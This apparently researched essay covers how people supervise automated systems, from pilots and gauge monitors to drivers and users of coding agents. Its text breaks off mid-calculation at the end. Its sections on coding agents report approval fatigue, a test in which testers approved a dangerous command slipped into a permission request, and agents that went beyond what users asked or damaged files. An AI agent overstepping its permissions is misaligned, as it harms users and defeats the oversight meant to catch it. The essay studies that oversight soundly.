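Pilots who used more automation thought ahead more than those who used less, and their thoughts strayed from the flight no more often. Their thoughts strayed when the descent was going well and when they had nothing to operate. These two conditions tended to occur together, so the study can't show which mattered more. The comparison between levels of automation is also weak, because the pilots chose the level themselves and only 24 answers came from the lower level.

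*Influence of automation on mind wandering frequency in sustained attention* (Gouraud, Delorme and Berberian, 2018) describes a more controlled test with 17 volunteers from the French aerospace lab. Participants watched a drone on a radar screen for 45 minutes on each of two days. An obstacle appeared in its path about every 45 seconds. On one day, participants chose whether the drone should pass to the left or right, then clicked again to return it to its route. On the other day, the system made both decisions and participants clicked to acknowledge each one.

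They therefore had to click equally often on both days, but they reported more unrelated thoughts when the system decided. These thoughts were significantly more frequent in the second half of the automated session than at its start. Their frequency didn't change reliably during the manual session.

The "manual" version was also highly automated, since the system spotted the obstacles and flew the turns. People apparently paid more attention when they made one small decision themselves than when they only clicked to confirm the system's decision. However, the automated version made only one mistake all session, so participants had little reason to check its decisions. People who have to approve dozens of correct decisions may soon start clicking without looking.

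### Turning to something else

Supervisors also fill the time with other activities. In 2009, the pilots of Northwest Airlines flight 188 flew about 150 miles past their destination, Minneapolis, while busy with their laptops.

*Boredom and Distraction in Multiple Unmanned Vehicle Supervisory Control* (Cummings, Mastracchio and colleagues, 2013) describes a four-hour simulation in which each participant supervised several unmanned vehicles whose scheduling software sometimes made poor plans. The software needed the participant's input only once every 10, 20 or 30 minutes, depending on the condition. Participants were distracted almost half the time and found it harder to stay focused on the task as the hours passed.

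But some of them performed well despite being distracted. The best performer paid at least partial attention to the task for most of the session. The runner-up scored only 1% lower, even though he was distracted for almost a third of the time. He switched back to the task at regular intervals and paid just enough attention to help the software when necessary. Four of the five best performers were distracted for more than a third of the session.

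This result depends on how the system fails. Looking up every few minutes is good enough if a poor plan does a little more harm each minute until somebody corrects it, but it's useless to a driver whose car will hit something in two seconds.

Other activities don't necessarily relieve boredom, either. In one of Tam and Inzlicht's experiments, 140 people could skip between videos for ten minutes. The median participant skipped eight times when the videos were boring and four times when they were interesting. In further experiments, skipping made people more bored, although the results were less clear for online articles and for people outside universities. Tam and Inzlicht also describe a study that tracked workers every hour. The workers were more likely to use their phones when they were bored, and were more bored afterwards. So a supervisor who picks up her phone for relief may find the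 system's display even duller when she returns to it.

Often the point of automating one task is to let people attend to others. In *Adaptive Automation and Human Performance*, Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues (1992) had 24 young adults do three simulated flight tasks at once. In three of the four groups, a computer took over one task for ten minutes at a time. People tracked a moving target more accurately when the computer was doing another task, but they noticed only 25% to 50% of the small irregularities in the automated task. They did no worse when they took that task back, so short periods of automation seem to do little lasting harm.

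### From fewer checks to missed failures

The same 1992 report describes the best-known experiment on complacency, which means checking an automated system less than the likelihood and consequences of its failure warrant. Another 24 adults used a joystick to keep a target centred, pumped fuel between tanks and supervised a program that monitored four gauges. Sixteen times in every ten minutes, a gauge went out of range. The program usually detected and corrected this within four seconds. When it didn't detect the problem, the participant was supposed to press a key.

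For some participants, the program caught the same number of the 16 malfunctions in every ten-minute block, either 14 (87.5%) or 9 (56.25%). For the others, it alternated between these two levels every ten minutes. Everyone worked for four half-hour sessions, and in the last 20 minutes the program caught no malfunctions.

Participants whose program alternated were soon catching more than 80% of its failures, while those whose program never changed caught only about a third on average. The second group improved once the program stopped working altogether, but still didn't catch up with the first.

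Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993) published these results and a second experiment in *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, with 40 participants in total. They report that the gap became substantial after about 20 minutes. When people had only the gauges to watch, they caught failures very efficiently, whether or not the program's reliability varied.

Participants neglected a program that failed seven times every ten minutes as much as one that failed twice. The common explanation that people stop checking a system because it works so well doesn't account for this result, which Parasuraman and colleagues found somewhat surprising. They suggest that people form a fixed view of a device when they first use it, and that the view hardens if the device keeps behaving in the same way. A program that gets noticeably worse every 20 minutes gives them a reason to reconsider.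 However, there were too few people at each level of reliability to rule out a moderate difference in neglect.

The participants also had good reasons to neglect the gauges. The researchers had told them to concentrate on the other two tasks, though they still had to respond to any malfunction the program missed. If nobody pressed the key, the malfunction corrected itself after ten seconds. These conditions applied to both groups, so they don't explain the gap between them. But participants might have caught more malfunctions if missing one had crashed the simulated aircraft.

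The evidence connecting wandering thoughts with missed failures is mostly correlational. In another study by Casner and Schooler, pilots who had nothing else to do while monitoring a flight reported unrelated thoughts up to half of the time and often missed events as a result, according to UC Santa Barbara. Interruptions such as calls from air traffic control also made them miss events. Casner (2014) links wandering thoughts under automation to difficulty with the mental work of manual flight, such as keeping track of the aircraft's position without a map display, though the pilots' hand skills were mostly intact. The pilots whose minds wandered may have lost practice at this mental work, or they may have been weaker at it from the start.

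Incident records also suggest that supervising automation leads to inattention, but they can't prove it. Gouraud and colleagues cite a 1994 analysis of incidents that aircrew had reported to NASA, which attributed 77% of them to over-reliance on automation and a probable lapse in vigilance. Such reports leave out the flights on which pilots relied on the automation just as much and landed safely.

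### Why people stop checking

Psychologists offer several explanations for this neglect, and they lead to different remedies.

One reason people supervising automation become inattentive is that vigilance declines over time. During the Second World War, the British psychologist Norman Mackworth studied why radar operators missed signals late in their watches. He had people watch a pointer that moved round a dial in small steps and occasionally took a double step. They missed more of the double steps after the first half hour. If this decline is the main cause of inattention, supervisors need shorter shifts and more breaks.

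Watching for rare events can be hard work, and people may tire from this effort rather than from having too little to do. In a 40-minute simulated drive in a partly automated car, drivers became worse at spotting hazards as time passed. They also did worse when the monitoring was more demanding, and they reported high workload and stress even though the car was doing most of the driving.

Mark Young and Neville Stanton proposed nearly the opposite in 2002. In their theory of malleable attentional resources, a person's attentional capacity shrinks when a task demands little of her. If the system then fails, the sudden demand exceeds her reduced capacity, although she could have coped if she had been busy all along. In their driving simulator, people also solved small visual puzzles whenever they had time. The more of the driving the car did, the fewer puzzles they solved per second of looking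 at them. Young and Stanton took this as a sign of reduced capacity, but drivers with time to spare may have seen no reason to hurry. If the theory is right, giving a supervisor more to do could help her more than a break would.

Neglect can also be a sensible response to a reliable system. Suppose each check costs a supervisor c in other work, and catching a failure saves a loss L. A check that always catches a failure is worth making only if the chance p that something has failed since the last check is large enough:

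p × L > c

If a check costs 10 pence of an operator's time and a missed failure costs £100, checking is worthwhile when the chance of a failure is above one in a thousand. If the chance is one in ten thousand, she is right to spend her time elsewhere, even on a day when she misses a failure. An investigator who sees only that day may call her complacent. On this account, urging her to be vigilant will achieve little unless her employer also reduces her other work or makes checking cheaper.

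None of these explanations accounts for all the results. Sensible neglect fits the finding that people caught failures efficiently when the gauges were their only task, because they gained nothing by looking away. It explains less well why people neglected a program that missed nearly half of all malfunctions. A decline in vigilance should appear even when people have only one thing to watch. But the sessions lasted only half an hour, and the program failed at least twice every ten minutes, so people had far more to notice than those who supervise most systems in actual use.

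*Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, a 2010 review, concludes that both novices and experts become complacent and that simple practice doesn't fix this, so inexperience doesn't seem to be the cause.

### Drivers on real roads

Cars are a harder test because a missed failure can kill someone. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, an insurer-funded US research group, and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology lent cars to 20 volunteers for a month and filmed them driving. Half of them had a Volvo that could stay in its lane and control its speed and following distance. Over the month, these drivers became more than twice as likely to show signs of disengagement, such as using a phone or taking both hands off the wheel, while the system was on.

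This fits the idea that people check less as a system becomes familiar. However, only ten people drove the Volvo, and they may have been unusually careful at first because the car and the cameras were new to them. Drivers can also take their hands off the wheel and still watch the road.

In the best-known fatal case, an Uber test car struck and killed Elaine Herzberg in March 2018 as she pushed a bicycle across a road at night in Tempe, Arizona. The car's sensors detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact, but the software never identified her as a pedestrian. The operator, whom Uber employed to sit behind the wheel and step in when the software failed, was looking at her phone until about a second before the crash.

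The US National Transportation Safety Board found that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the collision or reduce its force. It called the operator's long distraction a typical effect of automation complacency. It also blamed Uber for replacing crews of two with a single operator and doing too little to check whether operators were paying attention.

The operator's inattention is hard to defend as sensible, because the car was a prototype that could be expected to fail, and missing a failure could kill someone. She could have braked or steered at any moment if she had been watching. But people also look at their phones when they drive ordinary cars, so one crash can't show how much the automation contributed to her distraction.

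Some newer cars let drivers take their hands off the wheel on certain motorways while they watch the road. The NTSB has investigated two fatal crashes in early 2024, in San Antonio and Philadelphia, in which cars using Ford's hands-free system hit stationary vehicles at night. To find out whether driving hands-free makes people less attentive, researchers would need to compare the same drivers with and without such a system over months.

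### How much lost control explains

Automation can make work duller and take away people's control, and either could explain their inattention. Wohleber (2019), in *Vigilance and Automation*, describes a related disagreement about why vigilance declines. Peter Hancock attributes the decline to laboratory displays that bore people and deprive them of agency, which real workplaces need not do. Joel Warm and his colleagues argued that the decline becomes more likely whenever automation turns an active controller into a monitor, however good the display is.

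The drone experiment is the best evidence that losing control matters. Participants' minds wandered more when the system made the decisions. Monotony and tiredness don't easily explain this, because participants watched the same kind of display for 45 minutes and clicked equally often on both days. But they also found the automated version less demanding. Deciding may have held their attention because it gave them control, or because they had to look at the obstacles to decide. A quiz question about each obstacle might have held their attention just as well.

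One small result suggests that people can be engaged without controlling anything. Casner and Schooler report that pilots using advanced navigation displays kept better track of their position if they talked about where they were and where they were going. Talking alone reversed the loss of awareness that the displays seemed to cause.

*Out of the Loop, in Your Bubble* (Gouraud, Delorme and Berberian, 2018) describes a second drone experiment, which tested whether supervisors' minds wander because automation is highly reliable. Sixteen people supervised an autopilot that chose the wrong side of an obstacle in either 7% or 40% of cases. They trusted the less reliable version less and found it more demanding, yet their minds wandered about equally often with both. Unrelated thoughts became more common over time, rising from 30% of answers in the first ten minutes to 47% in the last ten.

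The level of reliability also made no clear difference in the gauge experiment. Both samples were small, though. In the drone experiment, the display also put an orange circle around any obstacle the drone was about to hit, which may have helped people because they could let their thoughts wander until a circle appeared.

Time on the task doesn't fully explain the mind wandering, since it had not reliably increased when participants spent 45 minutes making the decisions themselves. Being tired and having nothing to decide may together cause more mind wandering than either would alone.

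In the gauge experiments, all the participants had handed the gauges over to a program, and they had the same power to step in when it failed. Yet they caught most failures when the program's reliability varied, or when they had nothing else to do. So losing control of a task doesn't by itself make people miss the program's failures, at least within half an hour. How predictably the system behaves and how much other work people have can matter more than the loss of control.

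Losing control may not always cause boredom. Pagliari and colleagues connect a strong sense of agency with motivation and willingness to make an effort, which suggests that people with more control should be less bored. But in an experiment in *Exploring the Relationship between Self-Regulation and Boredom* (Struk, 2015), people played rock-paper-scissors against a computer that fixed the results, and those who lost every round were less bored than those who won easily. Struk suggests that the losers stayed engaged because they might still gain control, presumably by working out how to beat the computer.

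Struk, Scholer and Danckert (2021), in *Perceptions of Control Influence Feelings of Boredom*, propose that people get bored when they have complete control, because they face no challenge, and when they have none, because they can't engage with the task. Pekrun and Goetz (2024), in *Boredom*, propose a theory consistent with this, in which people are also bored by activities they don't value. A supervisor could therefore be bored because a reliable system leaves her no challenge, because she can't influence it, or because watching it seems pointless. Giving her back a trivial task might still leave her bored, but for a different reason.

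A better test would pair participants. One would control a vehicle while the other watched the same events and gave the same number of responses. Both would answer questions that required them to examine each obstacle, and then both would face the same failure. If the watcher still noticed the failure later than their partner did, lack of control would be a much more likely cause of the delay than monotony or low demand.

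### How fast boredom sets in

People differ so much in how often their minds wander that an average can mislead. In the first drone experiment, participants reported unrelated thoughts in an average of 49% of their answers, with a standard deviation of 30 percentage points, so some reported very few and others reported them in almost every answer. Such differences could also hide real effects of automation in experiments with only 16 or 17 people.

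*Boredom, Technology, and Attention*, a preprint on people who supervise automated systems, measured how quickly undergraduates became bored during dull activities. Some reported boredom within one minute, and others took as long as 17 minutes. A short automation study could therefore end before some participants are bored. The pilots in the JFK approach, for example, answered questions for only about 16 minutes.

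Questionnaires about how easily people get bored, or how bored they felt at the time, did not consistently predict how soon students got bored. The students' own estimates were better predictors. An employer could ask applicants for a monitoring job how long they could go without getting bored, but applicants would have a reason to exaggerate. The students were also not supervising anything, and how quickly they got bored doesn't show how many failures they would have missed.

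Alerts that draw operators back to their task may not suit everyone. In *Using Variable-Rate Alerting to Counter Boredom in Human Supervisory Control*, Mkrtchyan, Macbeth and colleagues (2012) had people supervise simulated unmanned vehicles for two four-hour sessions, one with alerts and one without. The alerts seemed useful for operators who were distracted much of the time, but possibly unsuitable for those who could concentrate for long periods, because an alert interrupts someone who is already watching closely.

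## Working with generative AI when the person only approves

Someone who drafts letters with generative AI gets a complete draft every few minutes and can read all of it before accepting it, whereas someone who watches a gauge has little to judge while waiting for a rare failure. *Dual pathways of generative AI use* (2026) contrasts such work with older automation that replaced human labour. With generative AI, the employee stays active by questioning and refining each draft.

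Nothing goes out until she accepts it, which should protect her from the inattention that develops when people supervise a system that runs without them. But she may contribute very little. *Perceived Generative AI Complementarity in Relation to Job Engagement and Job Embeddedness* (2026) cites experimental evidence that AI shifts professional writing from rough drafting towards generating ideas and editing. If the AI also supplies the ideas and does the editing, she only approves the result.

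### Three ways to write a story

*Designing human and generative AI collaboration* (Hosanagar and Ahn, 2026) tests what happens when people only approve. Hosanagar and Ahn had 285 students write a 1,000-word story without AI on one day and another with ChatGPT 3.5 on a second day. For the second story, they randomly assigned each student to one of three ways of dividing the work with ChatGPT. The last column of the table shows how similar in content the stories in each group were, with 1 as the maximum.

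| Design | Ideas and outline | Drafting and editing | Similarity of stories |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human Confirmation | AI, with the person accepting or rejecting | AI, with the person accepting or rejecting | 0.779 |
| Human Creativity | Person alone | AI, with the person accepting or rejecting | 0.710 |
| Copilot | Person and AI together | Person and AI together | 0.743 |
| No AI (first day) | Person alone | Person alone | 0.647 |

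The students reported similar times for the three designs. All three groups were faster than on the first day, by an average of 36.2%, but some of that improvement may have come from practice.

Two fellow students and two outside raters scored each story from 1 to 7. To compare the designs, Hosanagar and Ahn looked at how much each student's score changed between the two days:

(change under Human Confirmation) − (change under Copilot) = −0.43 points

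This is about a third of the standard deviation of individual ratings. The corresponding gap between Human Confirmation and Human Creativity was −0.27 and not statistically significant. Under Human Confirmation, students' stories were also less interesting than the ones they had written alone, averaging 4.72 against 4.96.

Students in the Human Confirmation group were less satisfied with the writing process on the second day than those in the other groups. They also felt it gave them less flexibility to achieve what they wanted. Their average flexibility rating fell from 5.10 to 4.31 between the two days. This evidence is weaker than the evidence on quality, because when Hosanagar and Ahn compared how much these ratings had changed in each group, the differences were in the same direction but could have been due to chance.

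In essays about the experience, students in the Human Confirmation group expressed less pride in their stories. One felt "super removed from the content of the story". According to *The convergence paradox* (2026), people in other experiments who wrote with AI felt less ownership of the text even when they claimed to be its author, and their sense of ownership returned only as they contributed more of their own to the work.

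The Human Creativity group also only accepted or rejected text during drafting and editing. Yet its members were about as proud of their stories as members of the Copilot group, who took part throughout. So approving someone else's sentences doesn't seem to be a problem in itself. People may mind it much less when the sentences carry out their own plan.

Human Confirmation restricted people more than most real work does. Hosanagar and Ahn told students in this group not to offer ideas, so those who disliked the plot could reject it but couldn't say what should happen instead. Some of the dissatisfaction may come from that ban. The students also used an early model, and a current one would probably write better stories by itself, which could shrink the gap in quality. Hosanagar and Ahn expect the gap in satisfaction to last longer, because they attribute it to people's wish to exercise judgement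 and feel that the work is theirs.

They also suggest that approval alone may suit routine tasks that give people no personal satisfaction. *The Impact of AI Execution Autonomy on User Task Performance*, a master's project (Qasemzadeh, 2026), offers some support. It tested exam registration, a task where few people want to feel like the author of the result. On a prototype website, 160 people registered for a set of exams. Some chose the exams themselves, some could edit the system's suggestion, and some could only accept it, reject it or choose again. Both groups that received suggestions finished faster, made fewer errors and gave up less often than those who chose the exams themselves.

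### Going back to working alone

Hosanagar and Ahn's students all wrote alone first and then with AI. Wu, Liu and three co-authors studied the opposite order in four experiments published in *Scientific Reports* in 2025. Braun (2025) describes in *AI can immediately boost worker productivity* how 3,500 participants did tasks such as drafting an email or writing a performance review. Some used ChatGPT for the first task and did the second without it, while others did both alone.

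In *Gen AI makes people more productive and less motivated*, an article for managers, Liu, Wu and colleagues (2025) report that people performed better while using AI, but their motivation fell and their boredom rose when they moved on to a task without it. Braun puts the fall in intrinsic motivation (wanting to do a task for its own sake) at 11% and the rise in boredom at 20%. An 11% fall would lower a rating of 5 to about 4.5.

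These results suggest that people find it harder to enjoy doing a task themselves just after a machine has helped them with a similar one. They don't show that people are bored while they work with AI.

Braun reports that the researchers attribute the loss of motivation to a lack of control, because people who didn't feel fully in charge of what they had produced with AI felt less connected to the work. This may be right, but people regain control over the text when they work alone, so a lack of control can't directly explain why they were bored in the second task. They may have found it tedious compared with working with AI, or they may have had too much control, which Struk and colleagues also link to boredom.

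The researchers recommend that employers rotate people between AI-assisted and independent tasks. That would keep people in practice, but it would also put them through the demotivating switch more often. The researchers also recommend that AI outline a performance review and the manager then adapt it. Hosanagar and Ahn's results suggest that it may be better for the manager to write the outline and the AI to fill it in, at least for creative work.

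### Does discretion make the difference?

Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence Usage on Affective Work Well-Being*, surveyed 360 employees in three rounds. Those who used AI more reported better emotional wellbeing at work, apparently because they found their work more meaningful and engaging. The link was stronger among people who rated their collaboration with AI highly.

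A survey like this can't show that AI caused the difference. Cheerful employees may be more willing to try new tools, and good employers may provide both better AI and better jobs. Good collaboration also differs from discretion, since Zhang and colleagues describe it as including a clear division of labour, well-judged trust and clear communication about the AI's reasoning.

*Artificial Intelligence and Employee Innovation* (2026), a literature review, argues that workers who can decide how to use AI may reorganise their jobs around more meaningful tasks, while those who must use it in a rigid workflow may just go along with what it produces. This is a plausible reading of the literature, but the review doesn't test it.

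Research in schools comes closer to an experiment. *Effects of Gen-AI integrated science reading activity* (2026) compared two groups of primary school pupils with the same teacher. Those who read with AI support became more motivated to read for its own sake, and the researchers attribute this partly to a greater sense of autonomy. However, they worked in a single school and didn't randomly assign individual pupils to the groups. *Effects of generative artificial intelligence on students' learning motivation* (2026) describes an eight-week study in which AI tools raised university language learners' motivation, partly by making them feel more in control.

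These students still had to do the reading and learn the language themselves. That may be why AI increased their motivation, while AI that did much of the writing lowered people's motivation for the next task. Consistent with this, Lee, Yin and Jia concluded in *Scientific Reports* in 2026 that the psychological effects of AI depend on how people fit it into their work, and that active, collaborative use may preserve their sense of agency.

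Hosanagar and Ahn provide the best evidence that discretion matters, because they gave everyone the same AI and randomly varied how much say people had. But their experiment covered a single session of AI-assisted writing, so we don't know whether the effect would last through months of ordinary work.

### How people supervise coding agents

*Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (Anthropic, 2026) analysed about 400,000 sessions with Claude Code, the company's AI coding agent. Each instruction led to about ten actions on average, such as reading a file or running a command. According to an AI model that classified the sessions, people made about 70% of the decisions about what to do and 20% of those about how to do it. This division resembles Human Creativity more than Human Confirmation.

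Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examined how the use of automatic approval in Claude Code changed with users' experience. By default, Claude Code then asked for permission before each action, but users could let it run without asking. People with fewer than 50 sessions approved everything automatically in roughly 20% of sessions, compared with over 40% among those who had reached 750 sessions.

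More experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for new users. (A turn lasts from the moment the agent starts working until it stops.) Anthropic concludes that experienced users still supervise the agent, but they watch and step in when something goes wrong instead of checking every step.

This interpretation is reasonable and fits what developers say. For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed another 115. Participants described setting limits in advance, following the work as it happened and reviewing it afterwards. They chose how closely to look based on the task's importance, their trust in the agent, the time they had and the possible consequences.

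But the increase in interruptions is weaker evidence of attention than it looks. A user who approves every action can stop a bad one by refusing it. Once she turns on automatic approval, she has to interrupt the agent instead, so she could interrupt more often than before and still step in less often overall, whether by refusing actions or interrupting. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* also stresses that experienced users give the agent more freedom without intervening much more often.

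Users also interrupt agents for reasons other than correcting a mistake. In Anthropic's data, users supplied missing technical context or corrections in 32% of interruptions, and 17% happened because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. In another 7%, the user already had enough help to continue alone. Anthropic acknowledges that experienced users may also interrupt more because they take on harder tasks.

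The averages could also combine two kinds of user, those who watch closely and interrupt often and those who turn on automatic approval and leave. The most experienced users may have differed from other users from the start. The data covered only people who had signed up since September 2025, so anyone who reached 750 sessions by mid-February 2026 had averaged about five a day.

Researchers could distinguish skilled supervision from inattention only if they knew what share of the agent's serious mistakes people caught. The number of interventions can't show this. Among Anthropic's staff, interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session between August and December 2025, while the agent's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled, so staff may have stepped in less because there was less to correct.

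### Approval fatigue

Automatic approval is a loss only to the extent that people caught mistakes when they approved actions one by one, and they may not have caught many. In August 2026, Anthropic replaced step-by-step approval with an automated check by default on several of its plans. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users had been approving 97% of permission requests. The company takes this as a sign that many people click without reading, which is one form of approval fatigue.

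You can't tell from the approval rate alone whether a person reads the requests. If one request in a thousand is dangerous, someone who reads each one carefully and refuses only the dangerous ones will approve 99.9% of them, while someone who approves everything without looking will approve 100%.

In a more informative experiment, Anthropic paid 1,053 professional testers to work on coding tasks and, once in each session, replaced the text of a permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% among testers who had already seen 50 or more requests.

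Approval fatigue would explain this drop. However, Anthropic doesn't say whether it chose the moment of the dangerous request at random, and testers who got through 50 requests may have been faster clickers to begin with. Fatigue can't be the main problem, since about 83% of testers approved the dangerous command even early in the session. Testers may have been careless because they were in a test environment and had no code of their own to lose.

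Anthropic published these figures to justify replacing manual approval, so independent evidence would be valuable. Willison (2026), a software developer and blogger, accepts that "confirmation fatigue is real" but wants independent confirmation of the company's claims about how well the new system resists attacks.

Independent researchers have reported similar behaviour on a smaller scale. Of the 16 people studied in *Options, Not Clicks* (2026), only three said they read permission requests carefully, and 13 said they chose "Always Allow" just to make the requests go away. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) tested 113 people who supervised a simulated agent that sometimes went beyond what they had asked for. According to Salerno and colleagues' summary of the results, people explicitly approved most of these unwanted actions when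 the agent asked.

People also can't judge every request by reading it. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 reports of agents causing problems with files. In 80 of them, users had let the agent act without asking, which spared them hundreds of requests per session. In 31, the request lacked information the user needed. For example, a request to run "python3 setup.py" looks routine, but approving it allows whatever code is in that file. Unlike someone approving a story they have read, the user approves this command without seeing the code.

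This may help explain why users in Anthropic's data rejected 39% of the plans the agent proposed before starting work, but only 3% of its requests to take individual actions. A plan describes what the agent intends to do in terms the user can compare with what she wants. People may also reject plans more often because there are many reasonable ways to build something, and rejecting a plan before work begins wastes little effort.

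Some people who stop approving individual actions rely on checking the finished work. Amplifying's *Coding Agents* looked at 230 changes that coding agents made and software projects accepted in May and June 2026, and 44.3% had no human reviewer on GitHub, where the projects keep their code. The person who instructed the agent may have read the change before submitting it, but GitHub wouldn't show that.

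## What a person must do to take over from failing automation

A person taking over from failing automation has to catch up with a process that keeps running, whereas someone approving an AI's draft can usually read it at her own pace. The person taking over must notice that something is wrong, turn her attention back to the task, work out what is happening, choose an action, carry it out and settle into steady control. She can fail at a later step even after getting several earlier ones right.

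### What can go wrong at each step

The need to take over is easiest to notice when the system detects that it has reached its limit and sends a takeover request, a signal that the person must resume control, but some failures come without one. Wang and Zhou (2026), in *Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving*, collected video and vehicle data from 16,446 takeovers in ordinary traffic, in cars that could control their own speed and steering. They reviewed 749 of the more dangerous takeovers, and in 323 of these the car was closing rapidly on a vehicle ahead. In about 30% of those 323 cases, the vehicle ahead was visible on the video, but the car's recorded data omitted it, showed it late or didn't match the video. The recordings can't show which component was at fault, but a system that hasn't registered a vehicle can't warn the driver about it.

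Bainbridge (1983) pointed out in *Ironies of Automation* that automation can also hide a fault by compensating for it. Suppose a pipe starts to leak and the controller keeps opening a valve a little further to hold the pressure steady. The operator sees normal pressure until the valve is fully open, and by then she has a large leak to deal with.

A driver who has noticed the problem must put down her phone, look at the road and get her hands and feet to the controls. Getting physically ready seems to be the more predictable part of taking over. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2025), a review of 100 articles, cites two studies in which the time this took hardly varied between situations.

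A driver may look at the road and still not understand it, because she missed the events that led up to the failure. In a 2009 experiment by Merat and Jamson, drivers responded immediately to the signal to take over but braked less effectively than when they had been driving manually. Venturer's *Literature Review of Handover Issues*, from a British project on driverless cars, attributes this to reduced situation awareness, meaning they knew less about what was happening and what would probably happen next.

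A person needs that knowledge to choose what to do. For example, a driver can't safely swerve into the next lane unless she knows it is empty. Time pressure makes a poor choice more likely, and Liang and colleagues report that drivers with little time respond quickly but tend to overreact.

Taking over requires skill that the driver may not have practised for months. Her first press of the brake doesn't complete the takeover, because the car may still be getting closer to the one ahead.

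### Hard cases and little practice

Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, wrote mainly about industrial plants. She argued that designers who regard operators as unreliable and try to eliminate them still leave them with the tasks that nobody has worked out how to automate. Operators must therefore still handle emergencies after the routine work has been automated.

The operator also loses the practice that routine work gave her. An experienced operator moves a process to a new level smoothly with a few well-timed actions, while a beginner overshoots and makes the output swing around the target. Bainbridge thought an expert who had only been watching for a long time might perform like a beginner. If the temperature then swung up and down, she couldn't easily tell whether the plant was faulty or she had turned the valve too far. Correcting her own mistakes would add to her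 work when she needed to be less busy than usual.

Knowledge of the process fades in a similar way. People recall best what they use often, and they learn how a plant behaves largely by controlling it and seeing the result. Bainbridge reported a concern that automated plants were relying on operators who had once run them by hand, and that later generations wouldn't have those operators' skills.

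Even a skilled operator needs to know what the plant is doing now. Operators who controlled a process manually sometimes came into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for the process. Someone who has to take over immediately must act on what they can learn in a few seconds. Bainbridge thought that only a reliable automatic response could handle very fast failures. She said that engineers shouldn't build the plant if they couldn't provide such a response and the consequences of failure were unacceptable.

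Her last irony was that the most successful automated systems may need the greatest investment in training, because their operators rarely have to step in.

Bainbridge supports this argument with examples and earlier research but didn't measure how much skill operators lost. Casner's 2014 study of airline pilots supports it only in part, because the pilots struggled mainly with the mental side of manual flight. If other jobs follow this pattern, refresher training that covers only the physical controls will leave out the skills operators struggle with most.

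### Losing track of the situation

Operators who have not been involved in a task have difficulty taking over from automation, which researchers call the "out-of-the-loop performance problem". In 1995, Mica Endsley and Esin Kiris tested whether a loss of situation awareness could explain it. Participants made navigation decisions for a car journey. Depending on the condition, they decided alone, received recommendations from an expert system (a program that applies stored rules to a problem), approved the system's choice, could veto its choice, or left the decision entirely to it. The expert system then failed, and participants had to decide without it.

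People with low situation awareness were slower to decide after the automation failed. The problem was worst under full automation and less severe for people who had kept some control over the decisions. Those who had worked with full automation could still report basic facts about the situation, but they understood less well what the facts meant.

Endsley and Kiris thought the most likely reason was a shift from active to passive processing. A person who chooses a route has to compare distances and delays. If a program chooses it, she can read the same numbers without comparing them. This would explain why displaying the information may not be enough to keep an operator ready to take over.

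The experiment measured how long people took to decide in a task where a slow decision harmed nobody. Awareness was low where decisions were slow, but automation also changed how much practice people had at making the decisions, so poor awareness may not fully explain the slowness.

### How long drivers take

Takeover time usually means the time from the request to take over, or from the event that makes a takeover necessary, to the driver's first deliberate action. An action is commonly counted as deliberate if the driver turns the steering wheel by more than 2 degrees or presses the brake pedal by more than 10%.

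*Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) combined 129 studies with a total of 4,556 participants. The studies reported 520 average takeover times, which ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds, with a mean of 2.72 seconds and a standard deviation of 1.45 seconds. Because these are group averages, they understate how much individual drivers differ.

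The table shows how much the average changed when researchers compared two conditions within the same study.

| Comparison | Change in average takeover time | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| More time available, compared with less | +1.35 seconds | Statistically significant |
| Using a handheld device | +1.33 seconds | Statistically significant |
| Eyes closed beforehand, compared with staying alert | +1.19 seconds | Five or fewer studies |
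| Other traffic, compared with none | +0.49 seconds | Five or fewer studies |
| A visual task that leaves the hands free, compared with no task | +0.29 seconds | Statistically significant |
| A takeover the driver could anticipate | −0.54 seconds | Five or fewer studies |
| A takeover request, compared with none | −0.58 seconds | Statistically significant |
| Second takeover, compared with the first | −1.00 seconds | Statistically significant |
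| A request with sound or vibration, compared with a purely visual one | −1.41 seconds | Five or fewer studies |

Age made no consistent difference to takeover time. The time budget, which is the time between the request and the point where the system can no longer cope, had the largest significant effect. People took longer to take over when they had more time, presumably because they saw no need to hurry. In one study, the request counted down from 60 seconds, and people took almost 20 seconds. Takeover time therefore reflects motivation as well as ability, and Zhang and colleagues want future research to separate the two.

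Because people do better on a second takeover, these averages are harder to apply to ordinary driving. Participants soon learn what to expect, unlike a driver whose car has worked perfectly for a year. Only five of the 129 studies used a real car. Liang and colleagues calculated an average of just 1.14 seconds from vehicle manufacturers' records of 1,143 takeovers, but those drivers were testing prototypes and were probably watching for trouble.

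Eriksson and Stanton studied takeovers without time pressure in *Take-over time in highly automated vehicles* (2017). In a simulator, 26 people aged 20 to 52 drove at 70 mph, with and without a distracting task (Human Factors and Ergonomics Society, *Over to You, Automation*, 2017). They took between 1.9 and 25.7 seconds to resume control, during which a car at that speed travels between about 60 and 800 metres. Their responses were slower and more variable with the distracting task.

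The slowest driver took 25.7 seconds to regain control, though she might have been much faster in an emergency. Her time still shows that an average can be a poor guide for some drivers. University of Southampton's *‘Takeover time’ in driverless cars crucial to safety* (2017) says the researchers want designers to consider the whole range. Martens and Zhang (2020), in *Transition from automated to manual driving*, raise the same problem with the meta-analysis, because individual drivers could have been much slower than the group averages, and the drivers who crash are outliers.

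### Seven seconds at 120 km/h

Many experiments give drivers seven seconds. At 120 km/h a car covers about 33 metres per second, so it travels about 233 metres in that time. Suppose there is a stationary lorry 233 metres ahead, the driver can't change lanes, and the car keeps its speed until she brakes. With v as the speed in metres per second and d as the distance left when she starts braking, she has to slow down at a constant rate of at least:

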